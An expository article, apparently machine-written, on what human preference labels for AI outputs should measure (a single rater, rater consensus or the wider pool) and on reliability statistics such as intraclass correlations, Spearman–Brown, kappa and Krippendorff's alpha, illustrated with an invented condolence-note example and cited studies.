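# What human preference labels should be measured against: a single rater, rater consensus or the pool of possible raters

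## Preference labels, reliability and the three possible targets

A preference label is a record of which of two AI outputs a person judged better. Developers collect many of these labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better, even if they couldn't write either one. The people who judge the outputs are called raters or annotators. They often disagree with each other, and a rater who sees the same two outputs again weeks later may choose differently.

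How much this matters depends on what the labels ought to measure. The target could be the lasting preference of the person who gave the label, the verdict of the particular raters who worked on that pair, or the judgment to expect, on average, from everyone who might have rated it. The same set of labels can be excellent evidence about one of these and poor evidence about another. Statisticians met this problem in the 1880s in the marking of examination scripts.

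### How a label comes about

A developer has a model write two responses to a prompt, shows the prompt and both responses to a rater, and records the rater's choice as the preference label. For example, the prompt might ask for help with a condolence note to a colleague. Output A is three plain sentences, and Output B is longer and warmer.

Many interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie option, so the rater must favor one response. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and train only on whether the rater chose A or B. Either way, the label records only a comparison, so the condolence note a rater prefers may still be dreadful.

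The raters may be professionals who are hired by a data vendor and work from long written instructions, or ordinary chatbot users who see two answers side by side and pick one.

Developers use preference labels for training and evaluation. In training, they fit a reward model, which learns from the labels to score outputs, and then use its scores to guide the training of another model. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In evaluation, they use the labels to find out which of two systems people prefer. The public website Arena collects such votes and lets voters declare a tie. Researchers also treat human labels as the correct answers when they test automated judges, which are AI models that compare outputs in place of human raters.

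### Reliability, validity and agreement

A measurement is reliable if it comes out much the same when someone repeats it under similar conditions. It is valid to the extent that differences in the thing of interest produce the differences in the measurement. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* illustrates both with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads five pounds heavy every morning is perfectly reliable but less valid than an accurate one, and repeated weighings will not make it a good instrument for measuring height.

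Human raters can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on labelling in education research, gives the example of a scheme that equates a student's engagement with raising a hand. Raters who follow it may agree closely, but they will miss every student who is paying attention quietly. Raters of AI outputs who all favour the longer answer would be just as consistent, whether or not the length helps the user.

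Interrater reliability is the share of the variance in ratings (their spread around the average) that different raters have in common. Intrarater reliability is the share that recurs when the same rater judges the same items again. The two can differ greatly in a single dataset, because a person can have consistent preferences that nobody else shares.

Agreement between raters also differs from correlation. Two raters agree when they give the same answer. Their ratings correlate when they put the items in the same order, whatever numbers they use. In *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, Stemler (2004) objected to the habit of reporting "interrater reliability" as if it were one thing, since agreement can be high while correlation is low, or the reverse.

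Two raters' scores can be perfectly correlated even if the raters never agree. For example, two raters grade three pairs on the five-point scale, where 1 stands for "A much better", 3 for a tie and 5 for "B much better". One rater gives 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect because the second rater's scores are always two points higher. With essay marks, subtracting two points from the lenient marker's scores would fix the difference. With preference scores the gap matters more, because the midpoint separates votes for A from votes for B. On the middle pair, the first rater's 2 is a vote for A and the second rater's 4 is a vote for B, so the two contradict each other once a developer reduces the scores to choices.

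Raw agreement can mislead as well. Two raters who toss coins will agree on about half of all pairs. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which takes the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If raters agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

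None of these figures measures error directly. Measuring a label's error requires a target, the quantity that the label ought to measure.

### A true score, but whose?

In 1888 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed that the theory of errors, which astronomers and physicists used for their observations, also applied to the marks that examiners give to essays. Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, traces to that proposal the most famous equation in psychological measurement:

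$$\text{observed rating} = \text{true score} + \text{error}$$

Classical test theory splits a rating into a true score and an error. This split is closer to a definition than to a claim about the world, and Borsboom's chapter opens with Philip Levy's remark that "nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory." The true score is the average that the rating would have over an endless series of independent repetitions, and the error is the rating minus that average, so errors cancel out in the long run by definition.

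The target therefore depends on what counts as a repetition. For Edgeworth, it was another critic reading the same essay. Two years later, his *Problems in Probabilities* defined the "true mark" of a piece of work as the mean of the marks from an indefinite number of equally competent examiners. He worried that a candidate might pass under one examiner and fail under another who was just as good.

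Two points in Edgeworth's work matter for preference labels. First, when two examiners differed by a constant amount, he subtracted the difference because it did not affect the order of the candidates, in effect choosing correlation over agreement. Second, he distinguished between a panel's error, meaning its distance from the true mark, and its distance from another panel. The typical distance between two equally good panels is $\sqrt{2}$ times the typical error of either one, because both err. Disagreement between raters is therefore evidence about their error but does not equal it.

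By 1968, the standard treatise on classical test theory defined a true score in terms of repeated measurements of one person, using a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Suppose we ask a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, wash his brain so that he forgets the question, and ask again, many times. His true score is the proportion of favourable answers.

The same equation fits Edgeworth's examiners and Lazarsfeld's Mr Brown equally well. But if a Mrs Green answers no every time, whether her answer contains error depends on what counts as a repetition. If a repetition means asking another person, her "no" is partly error, because it differs from the average answer of all the people who might have been asked. If it means asking her again with no memory of her earlier answers, "no" is her true score and contains no error. The equation doesn't determine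 which reading to use, so whoever collects the data has to choose.

### Three targets for one pair

Suppose five raters each judge the two condolence notes twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answer. Ruth, Sam and Tom choose the plain note, A, both times. Una chooses A and then B. Vera chooses the warmer note, B, both times. Suppose also that if every user of the chatbot judged the pair, 55% of the judgments would favour B, though nobody could see this from the ten labels.

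If the target is a single rater's stable preference, then Vera's is B. Her repeat is modest evidence for this, since someone tossing a coin would also repeat their first answer half the time. More repeats could settle it, and the other four raters' answers are irrelevant. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), on robots that adapt to the people around them, takes this approach. Participants pick the actions they would want from a robot in a given scene, and each of them answers the same 20 of the 1,800 scenes more than once. The paper estimates a participant's quality by how well their repeat answers match their own earlier ones, so it penalizes careless clicks but not unusual tastes.

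If the target is the verdict of the five raters, the label is A, by four votes to one in the first round and three to two in the second. This is a consensus label, which combines the judgments of the raters who took part into one label by majority vote, averaging or discussion.

If the target is the judgment to expect from all the users, it is B, narrowly. This is the pooled target. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), on automated judges, gives it in symbols. Let $p_h(x)$ be the probability that rater $h$ prefers B in pair $x$. The pooled target is the average of that probability over the population from which the raters come:

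$$p^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,[\,p_h(x)\,]$$

For a rater whose preference is fixed, as Vera's seems to be, $p_h(x)$ is 0 or 1. For Una it may be somewhere in between. If everyone's preference were fixed, $p^*(x)$ would be the fraction of the population that prefers B. Generalizability theory, a later extension of the classical model that handles several sources of error together, calls an average like $p^*(x)$ the universe score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes observed scores as only a sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions, dependable only so far as they generalize back to it. Somebody has to decide what that universe includes. All users of a chatbot, its users in one country and qualified grief counsellors are different pools, and they may well prefer different notes.

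With only two outputs to choose between, the three verdicts cannot all differ, and here Vera and the pool both favour B. The share of judgments in favour of B is 1 for Vera, 0.3 for the five raters and 0.55 for the pool.

### The people who answered and the people who might have

The consensus label is the majority of the five, which anyone with the ten labels can count exactly. A developer can only estimate the pooled target, because it concerns people who never saw the notes. The two are easy to confuse because both involve many people and both may be averages.

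The five raters may provide that estimate. If a developer draws raters at random from the pool and takes one label from each, the average of the labels is right on average, and its variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of raters. With five raters, it is still a rough estimate. In a pool that favours B by 55 to 45, about four in ten panels of that size would return a majority for A, so the verdict of Ruth and the others is not unusual. Adding raters would help much more than collecting more judgments from the same five, since asking Vera ten more times gives a better measurement of Vera's own preference. A large number of raters does not correct for sampling from the wrong pool.

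Some projects treat consensus labels as estimates that can be checked. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which concerns an automated judge of speech, collected labels from three people for most comparisons. It collected 20 labels for each of 30 comparisons to test whether a three-person majority matches the majority of a larger panel. This test makes sense only if the three-person majority is meant to represent something beyond those three people. A group's verdict needs no such check when the group's own decision is what counts, as with a jury.

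An average can also be much better than the labels that go into it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) sets out the conditions for this in comparisons between outputs that researchers built to differ in quality. If raters favour the better output on average and judge independently enough, the pooled result approaches the correct order as raters are added, even though each rater is only modestly accurate. A high figure for the average therefore doesn't guarantee that any one label is good. If most of the pool prefers the worse output, adding raters instead makes the pooled result more likely to be wrong.

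### What counts as error

Scoring the same ten labels against each target gives very different error counts.

| Target | Its value for this pair | Labels out of ten that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's own stable preference | A for Ruth, Sam and Tom; B for Vera; unclear for Una | at most 1 |
| Majority of the five raters | A | 3 |
| Expected judgment of the pool | B, by 55 to 45 | 7 |

The last row treats the pool's judgment as a choice between A and B. If the target is instead the figure of 0.55, only an average of labels can come close to it.

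Standard RLHF tends to treat disagreement as error. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that the standard preference model assumes all raters share one underlying preference mechanism. Under that assumption, Vera can differ from Ruth only by chance. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on work by researchers who reject the assumption and argue that disagreement may come from an ambiguous text, different readings of it or different values.

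Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the error reading when raters understand the question alike, their views are stable, and the interface captures those views without distortion. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer probably meet these conditions, but the condolence notes may not. If Ruth takes "helpful" to mean informative and Vera takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they have answered different questions and need a better instruction. Repeating the task will not expose the problem, because each will keep giving the same answer. This failure of validity can spoil a label under any of the three targets.

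Suppose, though, that the instructions are clear and Vera simply likes the warmer note. A data manager who sees her outvoted in both rounds might drop her as a poor rater. If the target is the majority of the five, dropping her removes two of the three errors. If the target is each rater's own preference, it discards two good measurements. If the target is the pool, it makes the estimate worse, because the share of labels in favour of B falls from 0.3 to 0.125 when it should be 0.55.

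## How a rating divides into shared, personal and momentary parts

Vera and Una both voted against the plain condolence note, Vera twice and Una once. Their votes probably have different causes, though a tally would not show this. Vera seems to have a taste that most of the panel does not share, while Una may have wavered over a close call. Generalizability theory separates such causes across a whole dataset by estimating how much each contributes to the variance of the ratings. Engineers do much the same when they test a gauge, separating variation between the items from variation due to the measuring system and variation between repeated measurements. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adapts this method to AI judges.

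### The model

Suppose raters score each pair of outputs on a scale with zero for a tie, positive numbers for B and negative numbers for A. An item is one pair, and $y_{ijt}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ on occasion $t$. The random-effects model writes this score as a sum:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

The mean $\mu$ is the average over all items, raters and occasions. It will be close to zero if the developer shuffles which output appears as A. The item effect $a_i$ is the pool's average score for item $i$ minus $\mu$, so $\mu + a_i$ is the pooled target, expressed as a score. The rater effect $b_j$ is a tendency that rater $j$ shows on every item, such as favouring whichever output comes second.

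The item-by-rater effect $c_{ij}$ is the rest of what rater $j$ consistently thinks of item $i$. It includes Vera's liking for the warmer note. The momentary error $e_{ijt}$ covers anything that doesn't recur when the same rater judges the same item again, such as a misreading, a slip of the mouse or a toss-up between two answers that seem equally good. The other terms add up to the rater's stable view of the item.

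The effects are random in the sense that the items, raters and occasions count as samples from larger populations. The model takes the effects to be uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\sigma_y^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

*Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, explains a vocabulary for observational research in which each source of variance is a facet. Items are usually the facet of differentiation, because researchers want to tell them apart. Raters, whose differences researchers usually want to average out, are usually a facet of generalization. These roles depend on the study's purpose, so someone who wants to learn how Vera's taste differs from Ruth's has no reason to average out that difference.

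In an invented example with no rater effect, the shared variance $\sigma_a^2$ is 0.40, the rater-specific variance $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.35 and the variance of the momentary error $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.25, for a total of 1. The standard deviation of the item effects is then 0.63, the square root of 0.40. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a pair on which 55% of the pool's judgments favour B, like the condolence notes, has an item effect of only about 0.1, which makes it a very close call by the standards of this dataset.

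### Why leniency drops out of a comparison

The example can leave out the rater effect because general leniency, the most familiar such effect, does not affect a comparison. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) make this point in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* about judges who compare pieces of students' work instead of marking them. It doesn't matter where a judge would place each piece on a scale, because only the difference between the two pieces counts.

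The algebra is one subtraction. Suppose rater $j$ privately scores an output as its general quality $q$, plus the rater's leniency $l_j$, plus a personal liking $d$ for that output. The preference for B over A is the difference between two such scores:

$$(q_B + l_j + d_{Bj}) - (q_A + l_j + d_{Aj}) = (q_B - q_A) + (d_{Bj} - d_{Aj})$$

Subtracting one rating from the other cancels any tendency Vera has to give high marks (her leniency). The difference in quality becomes the item effect, and the difference in personal liking becomes the item-by-rater effect, which still reflects her taste for warmth.

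Bias towards outputs in a particular position also persists. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had AI judges compare systems in both orders and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring one system overall, but it still distorts individual labels.

### Two reliabilities from one set of ratings

When two raters score the same item, the only varying part their scores have in common is the item effect. The covariance of their scores is therefore $\sigma_a^2$. Dividing it by the total variance gives the interrater reliability:

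$$R_{\text{inter}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{0.40}{1} = 0.40$$

When one rater scores the same item twice, the item-by-rater effect recurs as well, and it joins the numerator:

$$R_{\text{intra}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{0.75}{1} = 0.75$$

Under this model, the intrarater figure is always at least as high as the interrater figure. The difference between them is the rater-specific share, here 0.35, and 1 minus the intrarater figure is the momentary share, here 0.25. A developer can therefore calculate all three shares from the two figures.

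A developer who has only the interrater figure knows much less. Two other datasets could also have a figure of 0.40 for different reasons. In one, the remaining 0.60 is all rater-specific. Every rater would give exactly the same scores again, and they disagree because they want different things, so each score perfectly records one person's preference. In the other, the remaining 0.60 is all momentary. The raters have identical stable views but express them carelessly, so a score measures its own author's preference as poorly as it measures the pool's.

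The opposite mistake is to treat a rater's consistency as consensus. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 repeated trials with two older OpenAI models as judges. The share of variance that recurred from trial to trial was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, the paper attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to noise within questions and the other 55.3% to genuine differences in quality. The 44.7% is a fair estimate of momentary error, but the 55.3% overstates differences in quality because a judge's personal preferences recur across trials as consistently as its assessments of quality.

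### Why the split needs repeated ratings

Most datasets contain at most one rating from each rater for each item. In the invented example, an analyst of such data would find a shared variance of 0.40 and a remainder of 0.60. The analyst could not tell whether the remainder was 0.35 taste and 0.25 carelessness, all taste, or all carelessness, because each rating includes $c_{ij}$ and $e_{ij}$ only as a sum. Ten Hove and colleagues combine them into one term for this reason. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* leaves the interaction out of its model entirely, so the whole remainder is called "error".

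The name "error" suits the pooled target, but if the target is the rater's own preference, more than half of this "error" is what the developer wanted to measure.

A second rating breaks the tie. When the same rater judges the same item twice, everything but the momentary error cancels in the difference between the two scores. Half the average squared difference therefore estimates $\sigma_e^2$. Doing the same with two different raters gives the whole remainder:

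$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{ij1} - y_{ij2})^2\big] = \sigma_e^2 = 0.25$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{ij1} - y_{ik1})^2\big] = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2 = 0.60$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the rater-specific variance, 0.35.

Analysis of variance, the classical method, does this for all the raters at once. It computes a mean square for each source and then solves for the variances. A mean square is an average squared deviation, scaled so that the sources are comparable. If five raters judge every item twice in the invented example, the expected mean square is 0.25 for repeats, 0.25 + 2 × 0.35 = 0.95 for the item-by-rater effect, and 0.95 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.95 for items. The item-by-rater variance is then (0.95 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.35, and the item variance is (4.95 − 0.95) / 10 = 0.40.

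*Intra-Examiner and Inter-Examiner Reproducibility of Paraspinal Thermography*, a study of skin temperature along the spine, uses repeated trials by two examiners in this way, with separate terms for the subject, the examiner, their interaction and error. It also states the assumption that the error variance is the same for every subject and examiner, which preference data probably violate. Some raters are more careless than others, and people are less consistent on close pairs than on easy ones, so a single figure such as 0.25 is at best an average across raters and pairs.

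Real data also have gaps, since few raters see every pair. Analysis of variance works poorly with gaps, and in small samples it can return an impossible negative variance. Ten Hove and colleagues prefer to fit a hierarchical model by Bayesian methods, which can handle incomplete data. In their simulations, having few raters was the main cause of biased and imprecise estimates.

Repeat ratings help only if the rater makes a fresh judgment each time. A rater who remembers the first answer may just give it again, which makes the momentary error look smaller than it is. When Anand repeated requests to AI judges, 99.8% of the repeats at first came back as identical copies because the service carrying the requests had stored the earlier responses. This made the judges look perfectly consistent. With people, the repeats also need to be far enough apart for moods to change. If Una is in a sentimental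 mood all afternoon and rates the notes twice in that time, the mood affects both ratings and the analysis counts it as taste.

### Agreement and consistency

The ratios above are both intraclass correlations. An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. Published interrater figures usually take one of two forms, which treat the rater effect $b_j$ differently:

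$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The consistency form ignores constant differences between raters, while the agreement form counts them as error. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) computes both for human and AI judges, using consistency to check whether the two groups agree on which responses are better, and agreement to check whether the AI judges also use the human scale properly.

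In the invented example, consistency and agreement are both 0.40 when there is no rater effect. If some raters also lean towards the left side of the screen and others towards the right, and this adds a variance of 0.25, consistency stays at 0.40 but agreement falls to 0.40 / 1.25 = 0.32. Agreement is the better measure if the developer means to use single choices, because a lean can turn a vote for A into a vote for B.

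Often the developer has no choice between the two. If each pair goes to a different set of people, and each person judges only one pair, nobody can separate a rater's general leaning from their opinion of that pair. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that this design allows only an agreement coefficient.

### The average of several raters

The average of $k$ raters keeps the shared variance in full, while everything the raters do not share shrinks to one $k$th of its size. If $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

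$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + (\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2)/k} = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For five raters in the invented example, this is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12), or 0.77.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, criticize language processing researchers for routinely using averaged ratings but reporting the reliability of a single rater, which understates the quality of their data. They tested this on WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated how similar the words in each of 353 pairs are. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared them. The reliability was 0.574 when they used one rating per pair from each set and 0.940 when they used the averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the single-rater figure.

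Their definition of k-rater reliability also covers labels that are not averages, such as majority votes, for which they knew of no ready-made formula. A researcher has two panels label the same items, combines each panel's answers by whatever rule the project uses, and measures the agreement between the results with any suitable coefficient. They recommend reporting both single-rater reliability, which describes the labelling process, and k-rater reliability, which describes the labels that people go on to use. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, which compares chatbots' answers to dental patients, reports both for its three evaluators.

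More ratings from the same person improve an estimate of the pooled target much less than ratings from additional people. Suppose one rater in the invented example judges every item five times. Averaging reduces the momentary error from 0.25 to 0.05 but leaves the rater-specific variance at 0.35, so the shared part rises only from 0.40 to 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50, of the variance. With unlimited repeats, it would approach 0.40 / 0.75, or about 0.53. Anand derives a similar limit for benchmarks that use one AI judge, where extra test questions cannot remove the judge's bias towards particular systems.

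The five-rater figure of 0.77 applies if the raters are a random sample from the pool. Ten Hove and colleagues would treat them as fixed only if nobody else could ever do the rating. If that were the case, and the target were the average stable view of these five people, their tastes would count as part of the target. The reliability of their average rating would then be (0.40 + 0.07) / (0.40 + 0.07 + 0.05), or 0.90.

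The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that the raters' tastes are independent, which may not be true if the raters come from the same country or took the same training course. Anand compared five AI judges with downloadable weights and found that they disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them. The average rating from a panel of one family would still reflect that family's tastes, however many judges the panel had.

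Generalizability theory extends this arithmetic to further facets of measurement, such as tasks. A G study estimates the variance from each source, and a D study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a planned design would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both writing tasks and raters as facets. With two tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, and adding tasks raised both.

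### The ceiling

Noisy labels limit how well anything can appear to predict them. Imagine a model that predicts the pooled target $\mu + a_i$ perfectly. Its correlation with one rater's scores is the covariance, $\sigma_a^2$, divided by the two standard deviations:

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_y} = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_y} = \sqrt{R_1}$$

The ceiling is therefore the square root of the reliability. In the invented example, it is 0.63 against one rater and 0.88 against the average of five. For a model that perfectly predicts one rater's stable view, the relevant reliability is the intrarater figure of 0.75, so the ceiling against that rater's scores is 0.87.

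The ceiling differs from the performance of a typical human, though the two are easy to confuse. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports both. The study asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical attribute, such as a chiselled jawline, and averaged the answers. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability of that average. The human figure is based on the correlation between each rater and the mean of the other raters. With the five raters of the invented example, the human figure would be 0.54, far below the ceiling of 0.88. It is lower because it includes the noise of the rater being compared as well as the noise of the other four.

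*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports real figures close to the invented ones, for ratings of second-language speakers' fluency. One rater's reliability was 0.371, and the reliability of the average of 80 raters was 0.979. One rater's agreement with the consensus was 0.62, which the paper calls the human ceiling. A perfect model could reach about 0.99 against the 80-rater average, so a model that scores above 0.62 agrees with the consensus more closely than a single rater does but may still be far from perfect.

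A measured correlation can occasionally exceed even the true ceiling, as Wan and colleagues note, because both figures come from a finite sample.

### From scores to choices

Most preference labels are choices, so correlations between scores need converting into rates of agreement. Suppose each rater has an unrecorded score for the pair and picks B when it is positive and A when it is negative. If two such scores have a correlation of $r$, they lead to the same choice with probability

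$$P(\text{same choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is Sheppard's formula, from 1899. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves it geometrically. Two correlated normal scores behave like the positions of one random point measured along two lines that meet at an angle of $\arccos r$. The scores have opposite signs when the point falls in one of two wedges, which together cover a fraction $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the circle.

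The formula assumes that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero. Shuffling the sides centres them, as long as raters do not favour one side. Normality is a stronger assumption, and a dataset that mixes very easy pairs with near-ties, or that allows ties, would not satisfy it. The percentages for the invented example therefore approximate what a developer with similar reliabilities would find.

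| Comparison | Correlation of scores | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| One rater and another rater | 0.40 | 63% |
| One rater and the same rater again | 0.75 | 77% |
| Perfect predictor of the pooled target and one rater | 0.63 | 72% |
| Perfect predictor of the pooled target and the five-rater average | 0.88 | 84% |
| Perfect predictor of one rater's stable view and that rater | 0.87 | 83% |

The five-rater figure applies to averaged scores. If each rater only makes a choice and the majority wins, the perfect predictor matches the result about 82% of the time, because a vote discards the strength of each preference.

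A perfect predictor of the pooled target agrees with a rater more often than another rater does (72% against 63%) because its predictions contain no noise or personal taste. A perfect predictor of one rater's view also matches that rater's labels more often than the rater's own repeat labels do (83% against 77%), because its predictions contain no noise.

Suppose a model matches 78% of one rater's labels. If the target is the pool's judgment, even a perfect model would match fewer, so this model must have learned some of that rater's personal taste. The model could still gain five percentage points if the target is instead the rater's own preference.

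### Correction for chance

When both choices are equally common, Cohen's kappa in the invented example is 0.26 between two raters and 0.54 between one rater's repeated choices. These values are lower than the 0.40 and 0.75 for scores, although the people and their opinions are the same. A reader who compares a kappa from one project with an ICC from another could easily mistake this gap for a difference in quality.

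Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance in terms of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha accepts any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can penalize small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. Researchers dispute which coefficient is best, but skewed labels depress both kappa and alpha.

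Suppose two raters compare a new model with an old one. They agree on 90% of the pairs, and each prefers the new model 90% of the time. They would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the pairs, so kappa is only 0.44. If we record the same judgments as "left" or "right", with the sides shuffled, each rater picks the left about half the time. Chance agreement then drops to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.80.

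The first way of recording gives most pairs the same label, which leaves little variation between pairs for the raters to agree about. In an extreme case from Anand, a human and an automated coder checked whether papers stated how many test items they used. The two agreed on 86.7% of the papers, but the human answered yes every time. Anand reports kappa as undefined, but the usual formula gives zero, because a coder who always answers yes agrees with the other coder exactly as often as chance predicts.

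The ICC has the same weakness because it is also a share of the total variance. If a developer removes the easy pairs from the invented dataset, halving the shared variance to 0.20 and leaving the other parts unchanged, interrater reliability falls from 0.40 to 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, even though the raters are as careful as before. Anand saw a similar effect with AI judges. On one set of questions, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in scores when the judges scored a wide range of systems, but 1.9% when they scored configurations of ten frontier models.

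## The single rater as the target

A preference belongs to a person, so the most literal target for a preference label is the preference of the rater who gave it. On this view, Vera's vote for the warmer condolence note is accurate if she would choose that note again, and Ruth's vote for the plain one can be just as accurate. Only momentary variation in a rater's own choices counts as error, not disagreement between raters. The right measure is therefore intrarater reliability, which was 0.75 in the invented example, rather than interrater reliability, which was 0.40.

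### Where one person's preference is enough

The view fits best when the person who gives the label will also be affected by the result. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbots that remember facts about their users. Each of 87 participants used their own ChatGPT account to help build a profile of memories, then compared pairs of answers to questions from their own chat history. In each pair, the same model wrote one answer with access to relevant memories and one without.

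Only the user can say whether a mention of their job or family was welcome. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, users preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. Automated judges that had the same memories misjudged users' preferences, picking the personalized answer much more often than users did.

Predictable differences between raters also support this view, because pure noise cannot be predicted. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful various prompts were, and predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. Some of the gain may come from raters who give high or low scores throughout, a habit that would cancel out if each rater compared prompts instead. The single rater is also harder to justify as the target for harm than for taste in prose, because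 a chatbot's rules on refusing requests affect many people besides the rater.

Sometimes a single rater speaks for a group. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) trained automated scorers on the ratings of one designated person from each of three disability organisations. One organisation represents more than 3,000 learners with impaired vision in Kenya. Before judging any AI-generated images, its designated rater spent three months working out the group's priorities through a workshop for 16 people and consultations with more than 50 members. The researchers chose a single rater because this person had earned the authority to express a view that the group had negotiated. The target is then the group's view, which a representative can misjudge even if their ratings are consistent.

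### Asking the same people again

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

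The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the strong preferences. The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few judgments it could easily be due to chance. Answering "about the same" the second time would also count as a mismatch, so some of the 24 mismatches may come from people whose preference weakened but did not reverse.

The 68% figure is consistent with two very different descriptions of the raters. In the first case, they lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, so two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. In the second, they have a fixed preference in 36% of the pairs and choose at random in the other 64%, so two choices match with probability 0.36 + 0.64/2, also 0.68. A model with perfect information about every rater's leanings would match 80% of the labels in the first case but only 68% in the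 second. Distinguishing the two cases requires at least four judgments of each pair. Even then, the difference would be hard to detect, because all four judgments would agree in 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second.

One rater in the image study rescored some of the images after six months, on a five-point scale. The two rounds had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.54, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Most of the changes were one point. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that the rater had become more discerning. In one example, the rater lowered a score after noticing a blindfold on a blind person. The second batch was also smaller, which may have allowed closer attention.

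If they are right, the later ratings are better than the earlier ones, and the changes are not momentary errors. But the evidence is a few selected examples, and an observer can usually find a reason for a change after it happens.

Raters were much more consistent over a short interval. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar the two chatbot answers in each pair were, again on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs a second time in the same session, with the two answers swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Out of 24 repeats for each question, the raters gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. The two scores from the same rater never differed by more than one point, whereas scores from two different raters were that close only 78%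 to 84% of the time.

These are ratings of similarity, not preference, but they show that raters can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. Raters agreed with each other least about meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329 against 0.606 for form, yet they repeated their own scores for meaning at least as consistently as their scores for form.

An older line of work on text labelling found a much smaller gap between how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, and label them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators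 disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for typical items.

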